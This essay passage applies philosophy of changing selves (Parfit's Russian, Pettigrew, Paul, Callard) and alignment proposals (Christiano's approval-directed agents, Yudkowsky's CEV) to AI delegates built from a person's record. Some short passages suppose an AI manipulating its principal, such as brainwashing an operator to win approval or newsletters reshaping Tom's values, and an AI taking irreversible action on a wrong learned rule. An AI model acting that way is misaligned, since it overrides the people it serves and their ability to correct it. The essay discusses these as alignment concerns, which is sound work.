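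*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using preference predictors to help decide what is in a patient's best interests, which is closer to Dresser's approach. Doing this for Margo would require new evidence, such as what makes her smile and which treatments frighten her. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, a response to both Dworkin and Dresser, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska asks whether patients with Alzheimer's disease can still value things and not merely enjoy them. If Margo can, her present wishes may have a claim to respect even on Dworkin's view of why autonomy matters.

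People could try to prevent the conflict by stating in advance which of their wishes should prevail if they later seem content. Dworkin would have reason to treat that statement as decisive. But on Dresser's view, it would be another instruction from the earlier person, and doctors would still have to ask whether following it was good for the patient now.

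## Which version of the person the model should follow

Margo's dementia may have taken away her ability to judge, but healthy people also change their minds. When a principal's current view conflicts with the delegate's record, the delegate could follow the past self who made the record, the present self, a weighted mix of the person's views over time, or the view the person would reach after careful reflection. A builder can't avoid this choice, because a delegate that never gets new evidence follows the past self by default.

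### The Russian and his wife

The standard test case comes from Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document.

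Like the wife, a delegate has clear instructions from an earlier version of the person and contrary ones from the present version. The wife has some advantages, since she has lived with her husband throughout and can ask him what changed. She also has only a veto, while a delegate might be able to sign away the land itself.

| Version to follow | What the wife should do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
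| Past self | Refuse | The older man loses control of his own property |
| Present self | Consent | Whoever can change his mind can change her answer |
| A weighing of selves over time | Depends on the weights | Somebody has to set the weights |
| Self after reflection | Depends on what he would conclude | Nobody can observe that self |

### Parfit's argument for refusing

Parfit's case for the young man runs roughly as follows:

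1. What matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as remembering earlier experiences, carrying out earlier intentions and keeping the same character.
2. These connections come in degrees and can become weak.
3. When they are weak enough, it may be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self than simply of one person.
4. Someone can make a promise to one of these selves, and only the self who received it can waive it.
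5. The wife made her promise to a young man who regarded his ideals as essential to him.
6. The older man has lost those ideals, so he can't release her.

Parfit compares people to nations. Once historians know how far the Norman Conquest changed England's people and government, there is no further fact to discover about whether the same nation survived. Someone who thinks personal identity is a deeper, all-or-nothing fact will reject the first premise. Parfit claims only that the conclusion is more plausible if the premises about identity are true, not that it follows from them.

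If a smoker makes a friend promise never to hand over cigarettes, the friend can ignore later begging because addiction impairs the smoker's judgment. The Russian's wife can't refuse him on that ground, because his judgment is clear. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always waive a promise made to them, so she is bound only if the man asking is, in some sense, no longer the man she promised.

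Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's own principles to argue against this conclusion. Parfit thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If so, the young man had no right to sign away land that a later self would inherit. Likewise, a delegate built from someone's record at 25 might spend money that only their 50-year-old self has earned.

Beck adds that the wife will have changed too. If twenty years have made her a new self, her earlier self's promise no longer binds her. By the same logic, her marriage vows have lapsed, so she may no longer be the wife whose consent the document requires. This objection doesn't apply to a fixed model, because it doesn't change, but it also never gains experience that might help it judge the request.

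Beck's most convincing point is that the older man has lost his ideals but kept many of his memories, traits and projects. The wife made her promise to the whole man, so he should keep at least some power to release her. Most principals will be in this position, because adults' personalities change slowly. A stable personality doesn't prove that someone's convictions have survived, but it makes it harder to justify saying that a different person has replaced them.

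The story may also persuade readers partly because they sympathize with the peasants. A reader who thinks the peasants should have the land will want the wife to refuse, whichever self she owes loyalty to. In Parfit's 1984 version, which Beck quotes, the young man calls his later self "corrupted". Suppose instead that a young landowner makes his wife promise to keep the estate whole, then becomes a socialist at 45. Parfit's argument still implies that she must hold him to his earlier view, but that conclusion is much less appealing.

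### When the present self's approval proves too little

Following the present self is simpler. A competent person can change their instructions, so the wife should consent. But a delegate could then gain approval by changing the person.

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes how a well-known test for nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without removing any options, fails when a decision changes people's values. A nudge passes the test if the people it influenced are happy afterwards with both the influence and the decision. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that some decisions change the values people use to make that judgment.

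In Pettigrew's example, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child, though he strongly opposes it. He comes to love the child, and when he learns about the methods, he says he is glad, so the nudge passes the test. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew notes that in such cases people approve only because their values have changed. Tom's delegate could pass in the same way if a year of newsletters made Tom love the animal shelters it had chosen for him.

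### Choosing to become someone else

This problem can also arise without manipulation. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul considers choices that people make knowing their values may change as a result. Someone who volunteers at an evening club and treasures time with friends may prefer that life to being a parent, even though they would come to prefer parenthood if they adopted a child. Under the standard theory of choice, they should pick whatever they most prefer, but the theory doesn't specify which of the two sets of preferences to use.

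Paul adds that people can't fully understand some experiences in advance, so they can't assign them a value either. Paul suggests deciding partly on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. A personal model has a similar limitation, since a record that ends before the adoption can't show what being a parent was like for this person.

Pettigrew discusses two ways to deny that the choice is between two sets of values. One is to say that the person's deepest preference stays the same. For example, someone who loves rollercoasters at 20 and steam trains at 90 may have wanted physical pleasure all along. But with adoption, it is hard to name a constant aim that would favour staying childless before adopting and being a parent afterwards.

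The other way is to ask which preferences the person would prefer to have, but these second-order preferences tend to change along with the rest. The young Russian wants to remain a socialist, while the older one may be relieved that he didn't, so asking them which values they would rather have doesn't resolve their disagreement.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value. A student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. Her reason for going is partly something she already cares about, such as a good grade, and partly a love of music that she doesn't yet have. Callard holds that the student is answerable to the person she is trying to become.

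Suppose a woman takes a music class because she wants to become a music lover. A delegate that followed her record would cancel the class, and one that asked how much she was enjoying it might do the same. A delegate could instead follow her present wish to become a music lover. That is enough to book the class, but she can't yet tell the delegate which music she will value or why. Many such efforts also fail, so the delegate shouldn't act as though she already loved music.

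If the young Russian's socialism was an aspiration of this kind, his wife's refusal might help him through a lapse. Once he has stopped trying to live up to that socialism, she can no longer give that help as her reason for refusing.

### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as a group of selves who share one life. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that the idea came out of a long personal decision about whether to adopt. Each self scores the options, and the self whose turn it is to decide uses a weighted average:

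value of an option = w₁ × past score + w₂ × present score + w₃ × future score

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Here is how it might work for the Russian, with invented numbers:

| | Weight | Give the land away | Keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | 0.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Present self | 0.5 | 20 | 70 |
| Future self, as forecast | 0.3 | 40 | 60 |
| Weighted average | | 42 | 53 |

Keeping the land wins, so the wife should consent. Giving it away wins if the young self's weight rises above about 0.28 and the remaining weight is still split five to three. Pettigrew leaves open whether the present self should count for more than the others, and whether past selves should count at all.

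The scores are as much of a problem as the weights. The young man feels strongly and used the whole scale from 0 to 100, which gives him more influence. Rescaling each self's two scores to 0 and 100 would make keeping the land win by 80 to 20, and the young self would then need more than half the weight to win. The future scores also depend on the choice, because a man who has given his land away may come to be proud of having done so.

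Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise a different worry, that dividing people into slices of time ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person. The Russian has one life, and he can regret, explain or apologise for what he did when he was young, which members of a committee can't do for one another.

A delegate would also struggle to fill in the table. Its record covers the past self, but it has to ask the principal for the present scores, and neither people nor models forecast future values well. Pettigrew's formula is useful mainly for showing that a fixed record sets w₁ to 1.

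### Tying one's own hands

Limiting one's later choices in advance seems reasonable in small matters. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone at 1:00 wants to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather spend none than thirty. Five minutes after logging on, they would want to stay for thirty. By 1:31 they would agree with their 1:00 self again. An app that logs them off after five minutes gives them the result they want at both 1:00 and 1:31.

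The app overrules a brief change that the person will soon disown, whereas the Russian's change is lasting, and he may never be grateful for his younger self's foresight. Pettigrew considers a rule that would have people choose the plan they now think best and follow it exactly. Once someone had a plan for their whole life, this rule would forbid them from ever acting on a new preference. Pettigrew asks why the "dead hand of the past" should have so much control over people's choices.

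Suppose Harry Blackmun had told his clerks in 1972 to ignore him if he later wanted to stop deferring to legislatures on the death penalty. They would have had to refuse to help with his dissent in *Callins*, even though he had changed his mind through two decades of experience and explained his reasons at length.

Pettigrew also points out that removing an option may reduce the autonomy of the self who would have chosen it, even if the person as a whole can still be said to have planned their own life. A delegate should therefore accept instructions to ignore its principal only for foreseeable lapses in judgment, such as a gambler's requests for money at the table, and not for changes of view, such as a change in politics. The principal should specify in the instruction what the lapse is and when it ends.

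### Four ways to lose an ideal

Whether the wife should listen may depend on how her husband changed:

| What happened to him | Kind of change | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| He studied estates where peasants had received land and fallen into debt | Reasons | He reconsiders if the studies turn out to be wrong |
| He spent twenty years among landowners, and socialism came to seem naive | Accident | Perhaps nothing |
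| A brain disease left him indifferent to other people | Illness | A medical examination, or other changes at the same time |
| A relative who hopes to inherit gave him false reports about the peasants | Manipulation | Someone exposes the reports and asks him again |

In all four cases he might say that giving the land away would do the peasants no good, and his letters would contain the same request and the same argument. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if that explanation makes the evidence more likely. So if he would write the same letter in every case, it doesn't help the wife tell which case is the true one.

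He may not know the cause himself, since people can be influenced without noticing, as in Yang's experiment with the investment letters. A dated record that includes his reasons would help a little, for example by showing that the visits to indebted peasants came before his doubts. The other checks all involve doing something with him, such as correcting a false belief or taking him to a doctor.

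Even with a full history, it can be hard to decide which changes are his own. The clearest case is a change he made for reasons, because he would defend it by pointing to what he had learned. Changes that came about by accident are harder to dismiss than they seem, because the young man presumably also became a socialist partly through the friends and books he happened to come across. If his wife discounts his later view as an accident, she has to discount the earlier one too.

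Illness doesn't always discredit a change in someone's values either. Pettigrew notes that a serious diagnosis can change people's values by letting them see society as an outsider does. The cause of the change matters less than whether the person can still understand and weigh the considerations that used to move them.

Manipulation is the best reason to set aside a person's present view, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes in preferences from illegitimate ones. They list learning, reflection, drift and deliberate effort among the sources of change, and add that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A peasant who has stopped wanting land because he could never have it hasn't been tricked, but his contentment is poor evidence that he is better off without it.

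### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Some proposals for aligning AI imply an answer to whether the wife should refuse. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has long favoured systems that focus on what a person wants done next over systems that pursue a fixed long-term goal. In a post on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, Christiano compares three systems of the first kind. An imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do, an approval-directed agent does what the user would most approve of, and a narrow value learner does what the user would prefer it to do.

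Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states the middle design as a rule. The agent should pick the action a that maximises:

V(a) = how good the operator would consider a to be, on reflection

For each decision, the agent lists possible actions, predicts how its operator would rate each after thinking it over, and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Christiano notes that both "the operator" and "upon reflection" still need a formal definition. The reflection could be short, such as a few hours at a desk considering the next step. That keeps the prediction close to something one could check, whereas years of imagined thought might change the person's priorities in unexpected ways.

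An agent like this in the wife's place would have helped the young man sign the document, and would now probably help his older self revoke it. It has no cutoff in principle, because AI systems help people do whatever they want "at any given time".

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains why the timing of the approval matters. Suppose an agent considers brainwashing its operator into loving a plan. The operator might rate the plan 5 out of 100 now but 95 after the brainwashing. An approval-directed agent uses the current rating, so it has no incentive to change him.

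Byrnes compares this to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by deceiving him, but the imagined Hugh in Alex's head disapproves of the plan as soon as Alex thinks of it. The Russian's wife may imagine her young husband disapproving of her consent in much the same way.

An imagined judge can still go out of date. No person could rate the millions of steps an AI system considers, so a practical system needs a learned substitute for the operator. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the real person's. The substitute is a personal model, and it has a cutoff like any other unless someone keeps updating it. Without updates, an agent meant to follow the person's present judgment would instead follow their past judgment.

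Christiano replies to errors of this kind by arguing that a rough model is good enough. Even a poor one should predict that people don't want to be killed or manipulated, and that they would like the agent to ask when unsure. Asking would eventually correct the other mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, has objected that a system might learn a wrong general rule for what people approve of and do something irreversible. A less dramatic failure seems more likely when the person's values have changed. A model trained on twenty years of consistent answers may be so confident in the old view that it doesn't ask.

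Christiano also accepts that these agents have only as much foresight as their users. Predicting someone's view after long reflection is harder still, because the person would learn along the way. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that a model with fixed weights can't properly imitate this learning, since a person who studies a new subject for months comes to understand things that were gibberish at first. One commenter replies that a model could write explanations to itself and build on them. Even if that works, the model would still have to guess whom the Russian would talk to during those months and which arguments he would hear.

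### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) relies much more heavily on reflection. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what Fred would want if he knew the facts.

The full proposal is for a superintelligent AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act on everyone's behalf, but only where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky was still revising the idea when he published it, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

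Two of Yudkowsky's measures are also useful for a single person. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable that wish is, and it can be large when the wish depends on a decision the person hasn't made yet. When either is large, the imagined future self should have strong power to say "stop" but little power to demand anything. A delegate could likewise treat a prediction of its principal's considered view as a reason to pause and ask, but almost never as a reason to act against what the principal says.

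We can apply the idea to the Russian by imagining that the younger and older man both have the same facts and arguments. If the older man changed only because of false reports, the two should then agree, and the wife can follow their shared answer. If he simply cares more about comfort than he used to, they may still disagree however much they learn. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open in such cases and wait for people to decide. But the wife can't wait, because the document gives the land away unless she acts. Leaving a decision open favours whoever set the default, who in this case is the younger man.

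This approach fixes people at a date in some respects, but it doesn't freeze their opinions. *Arbital* imagines ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle, and calls for a method that would let them outgrow this. Changes count as improvements when they come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. The method can even replace itself if people would want that.

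However, the extrapolation begins with the people alive when the AI starts, and *Arbital* ties what is right to a particular person speaking at a particular time. The extrapolation also has no obvious way to account for a parent whose values changed through living with a child rather than through argument. Yudkowsky would include some of this change by simulating how people grow and interact, but nobody could check whether the simulated parent resembled the parent that the person would have become.

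Yudkowsky recommends that people helping one another be far more modest and not extrapolate beyond the point where the other person would readily agree. If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," his friend should accept that. By this standard, the wife may argue with her husband for as long as he will listen, but if he still disagrees, she should consent.

### Beyond preferences

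Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment research has relied too much on preferences. They object to three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent people's values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems will be safe if they match people's preferences. On their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, so a model can match a preference and still miss the values and reasons behind it. The Russian might give his land away out of concern for the peasants or out of guilt about his father, and his record would show the same wish either way.

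The assumption is built into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that this training reflects preferences only up to the date of data collection, while users and the world keep changing. The comparisons also come from many annotators, who usually judge something narrow, such as how well an answer follows instructions. This makes the comparisons a weaker guide to any one user's values than a personal record would be.

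Other recent work largely agrees. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) states that treating preferences as uniform and static is a widely recognised problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider using informed preferences instead, meaning what someone would want with better information or more thought. They find that this works when preferences change through learning, but not when they change through drift or deliberate effort, where the new preferences are no better informed than the old. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also allows such standards to override preferences sometimes.

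Setting rules for changes of mind is an attractive approach for delegates because it doesn't require a theory of personal identity. The law of agency already lets a competent principal revoke an agent's authority. A standard for personal delegates could make the person's present wishes final by default, with narrow exceptions for impaired judgment and for lapses the person described in advance. It could also require the delegate to flag requests that contradict the person's record, so that the older self would at least have to answer the younger self's arguments.

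*Position* (2026), subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also rejects preference matching but doubts that negotiation would fix the problem. If the people negotiating have bad values, the process can endorse those values. In the Russian's day, landowners would have had far more say than peasants over any rule about giving away estates. *Position* therefore calls for a minimum standard that no negotiation can remove. Someone would still have to write that standard, and a list of non-negotiable values written by respectable Russians in 1850 might well have included the rights of landowners.
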